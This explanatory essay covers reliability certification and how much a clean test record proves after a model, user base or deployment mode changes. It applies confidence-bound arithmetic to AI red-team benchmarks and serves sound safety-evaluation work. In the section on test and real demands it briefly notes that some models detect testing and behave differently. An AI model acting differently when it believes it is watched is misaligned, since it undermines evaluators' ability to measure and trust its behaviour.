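# What a Safe Record Before a Change Can Prove After It: Reliability Certification and Frontier AI Deployment

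## What a reliability certificate assumes, and what a regime change alters

Reliability certification means putting an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on how often a system will fail. Engineers use it for equipment that has to work on the rare occasions when something else goes wrong, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. Testers put the system through many situations in which it has to act, count the failures, and, if there are none, infer that failures are rare. AI developers now make a similar inference. Before they release a language model (software that generates text in reply to a written prompt), they try to provoke it into harmful answers and cite a low or zero count of such answers as evidence that the model is safe enough to release.

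A few terms apply to both fields. A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must behave correctly. The *hazard* is the probability of a harmful failure per demand or, for a system that runs continuously, the rate of harmful failures per hour. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which failures could have occurred, and a *clean record* is a period of exposure in which nobody observed a failure.

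A reliability certificate uses a clean record to predict future safety, and this inference works only if the future resembles the record. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, put that resemblance in doubt every few weeks or months, when they replace a model, open it to new users or change how it runs. A *regime change* is any such step that may alter the hazard. How much of the certificate still holds afterward depends on which part of the underlying calculation the change affects.

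### From a clean record to an upper bound

If a system fails on each demand with the same unknown probability q, independently of the other demands, the probability that it completes N demands without failure is (1 − q)^N. A run of 300 demands without failure is unlikely if q is 1 in 100 (about 5%) but likely if q is 1 in 1,000 (about 74%).

To get a bound, the tester decides in advance how surprising a result has to be. Call the threshold α; 0.05 is the usual choice. The tester then rules out every hazard under which a clean record would have had a probability below α. The largest hazard left standing satisfies

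(1 − q)^N = α,

which Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give as the standard upper bound at confidence 1 − α. Taking logarithms, N ln(1 − q) = ln α. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so the bound is close to ln(1/α) / N. At 95% confidence ln(1/α) is 2.996, and the bound is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% the numerator is 4.6. The continuous case runs the same way: with a failure rate λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), and the 95% bound on λ is about 3/T.

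### What the 95% refers to

The 95% means that a tester who follows the procedure will announce a bound below the true hazard at most 5% of the time, whatever that hazard is. This is a *frequentist guarantee*, and its strength is that it requires no opinion about how good the system was likely to be.

A 95% confidence level means that the testing procedure will wrongly certify at most about 5% of the tested systems that don't meet the claim. It doesn't mean that a particular certified system has a 95% probability of meeting it. Suppose a developer builds a hundred systems, each with a hazard just above 1 in 1,000, and runs 2,995 test demands on each. About five will get through without a failure, and the developer will certify them as better than 1 in 1,000. All five certificates will be false. The procedure has worked as specified, since it erred on five of the hundred systems tested, but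 nobody should trust a certificate from this developer. If another developer's hundred systems each failed once in a million demands, nearly all of them would be certified, and every certificate would be true. The share of issued certificates that are false therefore depends on how good the systems were to begin with, which the clean record alone cannot establish.

Specialists blur the distinction too. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim holds. That wording requires a prior, a statement of how probable each hazard was before the tests. The two readings give almost the same number if the prior treats every hazard between zero and one as equally likely, though few people who build reactors or language models would accept that prior. This near-agreement may be part of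 why the confusion persists.

### How many clean demands a claim costs

A claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence requires about 4,600 clean demands (4.6 × 1,000). A claim ten times stronger requires ten times as many. For 1 in 10,000, Ladkin and Littlewood's table lists 30,000 clean demands at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, also gives the 46,000 figure. For the same claim, it gives about 7,000 for a "best estimate" at 50% confidence, which analysts may use when they model the risk of a whole plant.

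The best-known British case is the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the computer-based primary protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand, as Bishop and Povyakalo report. A clean run of that length gives a 99% bound of 0.00092, slightly below the claimed figure. For a later reactor design, the UK EPR, EDF and Areva proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment and potentially 50,000 on a simulator, according to ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*. If all 50,000 were clean, the 99% bound would be just under 1 in 10,000, which ONR treats as the best figure anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Much lower rates are also hard to demonstrate because they require so much exposure.

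AI evaluations are usually smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to red-team evaluations, in which testers deliberately try to elicit harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used public test set, has 520 adversarial prompts. If none of them produces harmful output, the upper bound on the rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, at 95% confidence. That bound might be reassuring for a harm such as mild rudeness, but it is weak evidence of safety when the harm is help with a weapon and the product has millions of users.

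Kaur also turned the formula round. Fix a true rate of harmful output, and ask how often a model with that rate would produce a clean sheet anyway. The study's name for this is the false-certification probability, and it is simply (1 − q)^N again. Some of Kaur's results:

| True rate of harmful output | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
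| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

At a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a model is more likely than not to pass AdvBench without a failure. It passes StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73.1% of the time. Reducing the probability of false certification below 5% at that rate takes 2,995 prompts, and reducing it below 1% takes 4,603. These are the rule-of-three figures, reached by the reverse calculation. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. At a true failure rate of 1 in 100, the 5% standard requires only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

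Kaur concludes from this that benchmarks of the present size are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare ones. That seems right, though the harm rates in the calculation are assumed and not measured from any model, so the table shows what a test of a given size could detect, not how safe current systems are. A related calculation in the study shows how little a clean record can change someone's estimate of the harm rate. Someone who thinks a model's rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that should, after 520 clean prompts, lower the probability they give to the worse rate from 50% to about 44%.

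### The assumptions behind the formula

All of these figures depend on conditions, each used at a specific step in the derivation. Bishop and Povyakalo list the five that IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, sets for this kind of test: the test demands follow the same distribution as demands in operation; the runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of failure; an adequate mechanism detects any failure; the number of tests exceeds 100; and no failure occurs.

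A reliability certificate assumes **the same distribution of demands** in operation as in testing. Software fails systematically on particular inputs, so the hazard q depends on the inputs as well as the software. If demands fall into classes with shares p₁, p₂, …, and the system fails on each class with probability q₁, q₂, …, then q is the weighted average p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … The list of shares is called the *operational profile*. A test run under one profile bounds q for that profile, but the derivation gives no bound on q under another.

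Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not merely similar. Their example is software that stops performing its critical function when a certain combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The operating history contains no instance of that combination because nobody thought maintenance sessions were relevant. A new customer's equipment then happens to send it occasionally. The software fails regularly, even though the new profile differs from the old one in only one point.

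*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on evaluating software from its record of use, generalises the example by noting that software has many sharp choice points, so a small change in the profile can produce a large change in behaviour. However, because the hazard is a weighted average, moving a share d of demands from one class to another can raise it by at most d. Even a shift of 1 in 500 could therefore raise the hazard by twice a claimed level of 1 in 1,000.

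In AI testing, the mismatch between test and real demands is usually deliberate, since red-teamers write prompts that ordinary users would not. Kaur compared benchmark prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. How far the benchmarks are from genuine attack traffic is unknown, because there is no large public collection of it. Unlike a reactor, some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently when they do, so a test demand and a real demand can differ even when the words are the same.

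The formula (1 − q)^N multiplies the probabilities of passing each run, which requires the runs to be independent. If they aren't, the formula is wrong, usually in a way that overstates the evidence for reliability. In the extreme case where all N tests are copies of a single test, the probability of a clean record is 1 − q however large N gets, so 5,000 passes provide no more evidence than one. Reactor protection systems meet the independence condition fairly easily, because they normally reset after each shutdown and start from the same state.

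Benchmarks meet it less well, since their writers tend to spin many prompts out of a few templates. With families of 25 prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the usual correction leaves about 29% of the nominal sample. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count for roughly 150, and the bound would move from 0.57% to something near 2%. (Kaur warns that the correction is a first-order one and recommends modelling the dependence directly.)

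Independence also depends on what counts as one demand. An expert attacker who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run a single campaign, which counts as one trial rather than a hundred. The unit is unclear in a published disclosure for Anthropic's model Claude 2. Testers gave the model 328 prompts and flagged four, but they sampled five responses to each prompt, so they scored 1,640 responses. Kaur points out that nobody can recover the rate per response, which is what a user would care about.

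**Failures detected.** The formula assumes that testers notice every failure. Engineers call the device or person that judges each run the *oracle*. Judging is easy for a reactor, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. If the oracle catches only a share s of failures, the chance of a detected failure on each demand is sq, a clean record has probability (1 − sq)^N, and the bound on q grows to about 3/(sN). Missing half of all failures doubles the bound, and missing nine in ten multiplies it by ten. For a language model, the oracle is a scoring rule, often another model, and it also determines what counts as harmful, so a stricter oracle gives a higher measured failure rate for the same outputs.

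**There were no failures in more than 100 tests.** The calculation uses the single term (1 − q)^N, which applies only when no test has failed. In nuclear practice, the developer corrects the software after a failure and restarts testing from scratch. The minimum of 100 tests matters little here, because at N = 100 the rule of three gives 3% and the exact bound is 2.95%, and the gap narrows as N grows.

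The calculation also assumes that the same q applies to all N demands and to the next one. Ladkin and Littlewood state this as a constant probability of failure. ONR says that the configuration under test should be identical to the configuration in use, and that every test should begin from an identical state. For software certified through long use, the chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach requires exactly the same software throughout, with "no updated versions!"

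### Three kinds of regime change

Applying a bound after a regime change requires a *transport assumption*, a claim that failure probabilities in the new setting are no higher than those measured in the old one. What the assumption has to cover depends on the change.

A **new model** breaks the condition that q stays the same. Suppose a company has a clean record of 10,000 sessions with a coding assistant, then swaps the underlying model while keeping the same customers, tools and requests. Call the new model's hazard r. The probability of the clean record was (1 − q)^10,000, which does not depend on r because none of the sessions used the new model. An unchanged operational profile does not help, since the failure probability within every class of demand may have changed. The developer's intention to make the new version safer does not affect the calculation either. A corrected reactor protection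 system is also meant to be safer, but its test count still restarts from zero.

**New users or permissions** change the profile but not the software. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 1 in 50 requests to break into someone else's network. Among a few hundred vetted corporate customers, such requests make up 1 in 100,000 and add 2 in ten million to the hazard. The developer then opens the model to the public, where the share is 1 in 500, and the contribution rises to 4 in 100,000, two hundred times as much. New permissions can have the same effect. For instance, when a developer lifts a filter for approved researchers, a class of request that the filter used to stop starts to reach the model. The failure probability for each class of request may still hold after this kind of change, provided that the new users phrase their requests much as the old ones did, but the average across all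 requests does not.

A **new deployment mode** is a change in how the model runs: its tools, memory, autonomy, safeguards or number of parallel copies. It can undermine several of the certificate's assumptions at once, starting with what counts as a demand. Suppose a developer turns a chatbot with a certified bound of 1 harmful reply in 1,000 into an agent that works through 200-step tasks. If every step failed independently at the certified limit, about 18% of tasks would contain a failure. The old certificate doesn't support even that figure, because the steps are no longer independent or reset. The agent carries notes from one step to the next, so an early mistake can affect much later steps, and copies that share a memory can fail together. Failures are also harder to detect, because often nobody reads the agent's individual steps the way a person reads a chatbot's reply.

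Real releases tend to combine these changes, and a new model may arrive with new tools on the day it opens to a wider public. There are five views on how to treat the old clean record after such a release. The strictest is that the record guarantees nothing about the new hazard without an added assumption that ties it to the old one. A more hopeful view is that a weaker guarantee survives when the change is limited in a way that somebody can state and check, such as a bounded shift in the mix of demands. Some Bayesian statisticians give the old evidence partial credit, based on a stated probability that the changed system is at least as safe as its predecessor. A fourth group would restart the count at zero after every change, with a claim, a measure of exposure and a stopping rule fixed before any data arrive. A fifth group holds that the statistical certificate is the wrong instrument for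 systems that change this fast, and that structured judgement over many kinds of evidence has to replace it.

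## The view that the old record guarantees nothing

On the strictest of these views, no rule applied to the old data can give a finite frequentist bound on the new hazard without a linking assumption. People can hold this view without thinking that the changed system is dangerous. The claim has a short proof, and most of the disagreement is over how much the proof matters in practice.

### The proof

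Let λ be the failure rate per hour before the change and μ the rate after it. Someone proposes a rule that takes the old data and returns an upper bound U on μ. The rule may be as elaborate as its inventor likes. A guarantee at confidence 1 − α requires that

P(U ≥ μ) ≥ 1 − α, for every possible λ and every possible μ.

The old system produced the old data, so their distribution depends only on λ. U is a function of those data, so its distribution also depends only on λ and would be the same if μ were different.

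Suppose that λ is fixed and μ is 1 failure per hour. U must then be at least 1 with a probability of at least 1 − α, say 95%. If μ is 100 per hour instead, the distribution of U is the same, but U must now be at least 100 with a probability of at least 95%. The same holds for every larger number. These events are nested, since any U that is at least a million is also at least 10,000, so the probability that U exceeds every number is the limit of their probabilities. Each of those probabilities is at least 1 − α, so the limit is too. U is therefore infinite with a probability of at least 1 − α.

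The argument is shorter for a hazard per demand, which cannot exceed 1. The bound must cover the case in which the new system fails on every demand, so it must equal 1 with a probability of at least 95%, and a bound of 1 does not rule out any possible hazard.

Although a 95% guarantee allows a bound to be wrong 5% of the time, the only valid bound after a clean old record is infinite, unless the tester randomizes. If the old system was reliable enough, a clean record was almost certain, so a rule that gave a finite bound after clean records would give one almost every time. The new system's hazard could exceed that bound, so the rule could be wrong more than 5% of the time. A tester could meet the guarantee by rolling a twenty-sided die, announcing a hazard of zero on a 1 and no bound otherwise, but that rule uses no data.

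### When there is some new exposure

Suppose that the new system has since run for T hours without a failure, which happens with probability e^(−μT). A rule now combines the two records and returns some bound u whenever both are clean. It errs if both records are clean and μ is above u. Take an old system so reliable that its clean record was practically certain. The probability of error is then practically e^(−μT), and it must not exceed α for any μ above u. This requires e^(−uT) ≤ α, or

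u ≥ ln(1/α) / T.

At 95% confidence that is 3/T, the bound that the new hours give by themselves. It does not depend on the length of the old record. If the old record contains failures, a rule could use their number to choose which of several bounds to announce, but the number carries no information about μ, so this would be no better than choosing at random.

Suppose a developer has a billion clean sessions with an old model and 1,000 clean sessions with its replacement. The old record bounds the old model's hazard at 3 in a billion. The new record bounds the new model's hazard at about 1 in 334, and the old sessions cannot improve that bound. Pooling the two records would give the new model a bound of 3 in a billion, more than 900,000 times lower. If the new model actually fails once in 10,000 sessions, it would still have about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 sessions without a failure,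 and the pooled bound would then be more than 30,000 times too low. Without a linking assumption, the new model needs a billion clean sessions of its own to reach the old model's bound.

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved a close relative of this result. They consider a small trial in children that also uses data from an earlier trial in adults. A type I error means declaring an ineffective drug effective, and power is the chance of recognising a drug that works. In certification, a type I error means certifying a system that doesn't meet the claim, and power is the chance of certifying one that does. The earlier data are already fixed when the new trial starts, so any rule for using them amounts to a rule about the new data with a different pass mark. For one-sided claims about binomial or Poisson counts,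 which reliability testers use, statisticians already know the most powerful test at a given error limit, so changing the pass mark can't increase power without exceeding that limit.

In an example from Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 40 children receive a drug, and a response rate of 20% is considered too low to be of interest. The standard test requires 13 responders, which keeps the false positive rate at 4.3%. The adult trial had 12 responders among 40. Three methods of borrowing from the adult data lowered the pass mark for the children to 12, and two others lowered it to 11. A drug with a response rate of only 20% reaches 12 responders 8.8% of the time and 11 responders about 16% of the time. When the researchers tightened these methods to bring the false positive rate back under 5%, the pass mark returned to 13, so borrowing from the adult data gave no advantage over the standard test.

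*How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) treats this as well known and adds an exception. A basket trial tests one drug in several diseases at once. No single statistical test is the most powerful against every alternative in such a trial, so sharing data between the groups can bring some gain in power. A developer who tests several new deployments side by side might benefit in the same way, but the exception doesn't cover a record that closed before the change.

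### Identical system, identical conditions

IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard, makes the strict view a formal rule. It calls a component with a good enough history *proven in use*. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), that history must come from an identical system used under identical conditions, so good behaviour by a slightly different version, or in slightly different conditions, does not count.

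The standard's wording has been looser than that. According to a 2005 explanation by the standards body IEC, reproduced on Omron's help page *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, past conditions had to be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones. If they differed at all, the supplier had to show by analysis and testing that hidden faults were unlikely enough. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) reports that the software part of the 2010 edition required only "sufficiently similar" use, and uses an invented case to show why this is too lax.

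In Ladkin's story, a supplier has 100 temperature sensors in the field, all running version 1.4 of the software, and they have run for a little over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, that bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 167,000 hours, which is within the limit of 1 in 100,000 for the lowest of the standard's four integrity levels. The supplier then fits new peripheral chips and sells the sensor to a plant that runs extremely hot for a few hours every day. In the old plants, such heat was an emergency, after which operators shut the plant down and the software restarted. In the new plant, the software keeps running, the chips raise four error signals at once, and the space for logging them overflows. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, some 500 times as often as the bound allowed, even though version 1.4 has not changed.

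A German standards committee then drafted stricter conditions. Ladkin (2013) explains in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* that they would require the relevant statistical properties of the future use to be identical to those of the recorded past use. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification on reusing software, covers proven-in-use claims only for the two lower integrity levels. A draft third edition from IEC extends its requirements to the two higher levels.

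The bound carries over if future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones, even if no single input recurs. Ladkin and Littlewood read "identical" more strictly than this. They discuss an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours, far more than its intended use requires, and argue that the record would count only if exactly the inputs in the log came up again. They cannot see how anyone could show that. Their practical worry still holds under the weaker condition, because showing that two distributions over so many possible inputs are the same is also close to impossible.

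### The same obstacle in learning theory

Machine learning researchers met a similar obstacle in *domain adaptation*, the problem of training a predictor on data from one setting (the source) and using it in another (the target). For example, a company might train a spam filter on some people's mail and install it for someone else.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learning methods that receive source examples with the right answers and target examples without them. They asked which assumptions would guarantee a good predictor for the target. A popular one is *covariate shift*, which means that each input has the same right answer in both settings and only the mix of inputs differs. Two others are that the two mixes are close, and that some single predictor in the class under study does well in both settings. They proved that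 covariate shift combined with only one of the other two is not enough. For any learning method and any sample size, there is a case in which the predictor has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the target inputs.

One construction uses points on a line. The source contains only odd-numbered points, all with the answer 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points. The two mixes count as close because any interval contains nearly the same share of each. The even points could all have the answer 0 or all have the answer 1, and the learning method receives the same examples in both cases. Whatever it predicts, its error rates on the target in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

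If 0 stands for a safe reply and 1 for a harmful one, this is the situation of a developer who opens an unchanged model to new users. Covariate shift holds because the model responds to any given prompt as it did before. The old record contains no harmful replies, and a sample of the new prompts looks much like the old ones. Yet the new hazard could be anywhere from 0 to 1 until somebody judges replies to the new prompts. This is consistent with the earlier point that moving a share d of demands between classes raises the hazard by at most d. Here d is 1 because the odd and even points don't overlap, although a comparison by intervals makes the two mixes look almost the same.

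A guarantee does exist when the mixes are close and one predictor does well in both settings. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives it in this form:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance between the mixes + joint error + an allowance for sampling.

The joint error is the sum of the best single predictor's errors in the two settings. It depends on the right answers in the target, which are missing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point, that making two sets of inputs look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the settings are related, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. That is discouraging in the case of a language model, which can receive practically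 any text.

### Is this only the problem of induction?

An obvious objection is that the proof would rule out almost any prediction from past data. David Hume, the 18th-century Scottish philosopher, argued that past observations cannot by themselves establish that the future will resemble the past. If "the rate after the change" is replaced with "the rate from tomorrow", the proof works without further changes. Yesterday's data do not depend on tomorrow's rate, so no bound computed from them covers every possible future rate. If this disqualifies the old record after a model change, it also disqualifies the record of an unmodified reactor, along with every weather forecast and insurance table.

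The formal point is correct. Every certificate depends on an assumption of stability, and the proof does not show whether that assumption is good. Defenders of the strict view therefore need some other reason to accept the assumption within a regime and reject it across a change.

Within a regime, people have grounds to expect stability and can partly test them. Software fails on particular inputs, so its hazard stays the same if nobody alters the program and the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Engineers can check that the running code is the code they tested, compare this month's inputs with last month's, and watch the rate of minor faults. They can also disturb the system on purpose. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working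 as intended.

These tests are only partial, and a clean record is a poor detector of drift. If the hazard rose a hundredfold halfway through 10,000 sessions, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per session, the second half would still be clean about 61% of the time. People also look for new ways to misuse language models, so the inputs can drift even when the developer changes nothing.

An announced change is different because it removes the grounds for expecting stability. After a developer replaces a model, nobody can argue that the program is still the same, and developers usually replace a model to get different behaviour. But some changes remove more of these grounds than others. A new colour for the chat window leaves nearly all of them in place, while a newly trained model leaves few. The reply therefore defends the strict view well for large changes, but it also implies that the old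 record may deserve some weight after a small change, for reasons outside the proof.

### The charge of waste

Many engineers think the identical-conditions rule throws away good evidence. Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to object that the rule is "too Draconian". They accept that after a small change the old experience is no longer a sample of the same random process, and that even small changes can radically reduce reliability. But they argue that such large reductions are rare, so the old record is still relevant, only slightly less so. They find ignoring it most disturbing when the required reliability is extremely high, because evidence is always scarce in those cases.

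They are right that the record is relevant. But calling harmful changes "rare" is a linking assumption, and it is a claim about changes, not sessions. A developer who wanted to support it by counting would need a history of comparable changes. If 59 past changes had all left the hazard no higher, and the next change came from the same population, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a harmful change is below 5%. Few developers have made 59 comparable changes and measured the hazard after each, and even a billion sessions with one unchanged model would add nothing to that count.

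Medical statisticians are more open about the trade-off. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues do not discourage borrowing from old data, but they say that anyone who borrows must give up strict control of the type I error, and that the important question is whether the old information can be trusted. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted historical controls in studies of epilepsy treatments, and that the type I error rate in such designs can reach 100%. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying the extra error that a trial may accept to the observed conflict between old and new data.

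A safeguard of that kind would do little after a clean record. Zero failures in a billion old sessions and zero in 1,000 new ones show no conflict, so a method that borrows from the old data when the two sets agree would borrow heavily. It would do so even if the new model's true failure rate were one in 10,000 sessions, because all 1,000 new sessions would probably still be clean. Old data can also do harm when new data are plentiful. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* includes a result on how to weight old and new data when some of the new examples are labeled. Once there are enough labeled examples relative to the gap between the two settings, the best weight for the old data is zero.

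### What the theorem leaves open

The proof applies to data whose probabilities do not depend on the new hazard. Whether data count towards the new bound depends on which system produced them and under what conditions, not on when they were collected. If a developer runs the new model through 10,000 test sessions a month before release, those sessions count, provided that the tests match the deployment in users, tools and safeguards.

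The proof also concerns guarantees that must hold for every combination of old and new hazard. If some combinations can be ruled out, the old record can bound the new hazard. For example, if a developer could establish that the new hazard is at most ten times the old one, a billion clean old sessions would bound it at 3 in 100 million. A checkable limit on the change is one way to justify a factor like that. Someone could also assign a probability to the new system being no worse than the old, but the conclusion would then depend on that belief.

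The old record can also guide the new tests. A developer may use it to choose which claim to make, decide how many new sessions to collect, or point testers at the inputs that came closest to causing trouble. None of this conflicts with the proof, because the bound still comes from the new data.

Finally, the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of danger. The replacement model in the example may fail less than once in a billion sessions, but 1,000 clean sessions barely help to distinguish it from a model that fails once in 10,000.

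## The view that a guarantee survives a limited change

The impossibility proof concerns changes after which the hazard could take any value, but opening an unchanged model to new users changes only the mix of requests. People who think a guarantee can survive such a change argue that the old record still supports a finite bound on the new hazard, with the usual frequentist guarantee, if someone can say how much the mix has changed.

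### A bound for a new mix of demands

Bishop and Povyakalo derived such a bound for protection systems that face several classes of demand. They count the tests for each class separately instead of adding them all up.

Let nᵢ be the number of clean tests in class i, qᵢ the probability that the system fails on a demand of that class, and pᵢ the share of that class in use after the change. The probability that every test was clean is

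(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × …

As in the simple case, the tester rules out every combination of failure probabilities that makes this smaller than α. The bound is the highest value of the new hazard, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, among the remaining combinations.

Finding that value exactly is messy, but a small approximation on the safe side makes it easy. Since (1 − q)^n is never more than e^(−qn), every remaining combination must satisfy

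n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α).

The right-hand side works like a budget, and at 95% confidence it is about 3. Raising the failure probability of class i by a small amount x uses up nᵢx of the budget and adds pᵢx to the hazard. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the class with the highest ratio of pᵢ to nᵢ, which gives

hazard ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

If the new shares match the proportions in the tests, every ratio is 1/N, and the formula gives the ordinary bound of ln(1/α)/N. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by S, the largest ratio of a class's new share pᵢ to its share of the tests. If one class becomes five times as common as it was in testing and no other class grows by more, the bound becomes five times as high.

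This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the same failure probabilities determine both the old record and the new hazard. The tester also rules out the same combinations whatever the new shares are. One clean record therefore supports a bound for every possible new mix, and the chance that any of these bounds is wrong is still at most 5%. So a developer can finish testing before anyone decides who will get access.

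### How one rare class can spoil the bound

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the formula with 3,000 clean tests in five classes. Only six of the tests are in the third class, whose share of use then rises by 0.1 while the fifth's falls by the same amount.

| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share after the change | New share ÷ tests × ln(1/α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
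| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0008 |

Before the change, the 95% bound was about 0.001. Afterward the formula gives 0.051, the highest figure in the last column. The formula is an approximation that is rather cautious when a class has very few tests, and the exact calculation gives 0.040. Six clean tests in the third class are consistent with a failure rate there of up to 39%, and 39% of 10.2% is 0.040. Changing a tenth of the demands has made the bound about 40 times as high.

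That is still better than the bound we would get without information about classes. In general, moving a share d of demands raises the hazard by at most d, which would give a bound of 0.101.

Restoring the original bound also takes fairly few tests. With 300 more clean tests in the third class, its ratio falls to 0.102/306 and the bound returns to 0.001, whereas starting again from zero would take 3,000 tests. If the developer doesn't know which class will grow, those 300 tests are not enough, because a rise of 0.1 in the first class's share instead would make the bound about 2.3 times the original. Adding 300 clean tests to every class, 1,500 in all, preserves the original bound as long as no class's share rises by more than 0.1.

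The reduction in testing can be much larger for a product with a long record. In the earlier example, requests to break into someone else's network rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500 when the developer opens the model to the public. A record of a million clean sessions with the old customers includes about ten such requests, so the change raises the bound from 3 in a million to about 600 in a million. Another 1,990 clean tests with requests of this kind would bring it back to 3 in a million, while starting over would require another million clean sessions.

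Bishop and Povyakalo show that Ehrenberger's earlier formula for a new mix gives a figure far below the true bound in the five-class example. The formula averages over the classes, so it doesn't account for the case in which nearly all the risk is in the one class that had hardly any testing.

### Classes that nobody tested

If a class has no tests at all, its failure probability doesn't appear in the probability of the clean record. The record would have been just as likely if the system failed on every demand of that class, so the tester can't rule that out. The bound on the hazard therefore can't be lower than the class's share of use. In full, with p₀ for the share of untested demands, it is

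p₀ + max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α),

where the maximum covers only the tested classes. This is the impossibility proof again, confined to one part of the demands.

If 1% of use falls in an untested class, the bound is at least 1%, even after a billion clean tests elsewhere. A claim of 1 in 1,000 can't be supported until someone tests that class or keeps its share below 1 in 1,000. But the first few tests in the class lower the bound a lot. In the five-class example, an untested class with a 1% share would raise the bound to about 0.011, and 30 clean tests in that class would bring it back to 0.001.

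For this reason Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum number of tests for every class, however rare it seems. With 50 very infrequent classes and a minimum of five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. But five tests protect the claim only while the class makes up less than about 1 in 1,000 uses.

The minimum also assumes that the tester can list the classes. Reactor engineers have a reasonable list, since their classes are physical events such as a burst pipe, and they have to list them in a safety case. Nobody has a complete list of the things people ask a language model to do. A developer can put any requests it hasn't listed in an "other" class, but that class is difficult to test because the tests would have to resemble requests that nobody thought of.

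### How well the new mix has to be known

The formula requires the new shares, or at least upper limits on them, and tighter limits reduce the testing needed. Bishop and Povyakalo also consider a developer who knows only that no class will exceed a share p_max. Each class then needs (p_max / target) × ln(1/α) clean tests. For a target of 1 in 1,000 and a limit of one half, that is about 1,500 tests per class. With no limit, it is 3,000 per class, which means certifying every class separately, and a system with 50 classes would need 150,000 tests.

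A developer could get some of that knowledge from a sample of the new users' requests. Sorting requests into classes is usually easier than judging whether a reply did harm, so this evidence should take less work to gather than new test results. If none of 3,000 sampled requests falls outside the tested classes, the untested share is at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. That 1 in 1,000 adds directly to the bound on the hazard. The bound from the original tests and the bound on the untested share could each be wrong 5% of the time, so they hold together with only 90% confidence.

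*Reweighting*, another method machine learning researchers often use, has the same requirement. It counts each old example more if such examples have become more common and less if they have become rarer. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) is about software that decides which possible equipment failures in a power grid need a full safety check. When an automatic controller pushes the grid into a more stressed state, the software's old risk scores understate the danger. Reweighting could correct for this only if engineers knew how much more common each kind of situation had become, and the controller's behaviour prevents them from knowing that. The paper proposes checking a fresh sample from the new conditions instead. This works, but the guarantee then comes from new evidence, not the old record.

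### Whether failure rates within a class stay the same

The formula also assumes that qᵢ, the failure probability within each class, is the same before and after the change. This is plausible for a reactor, because a burst pipe does not depend on who owns the plant, but for a language model the failure probability depends heavily on how people phrase their requests.

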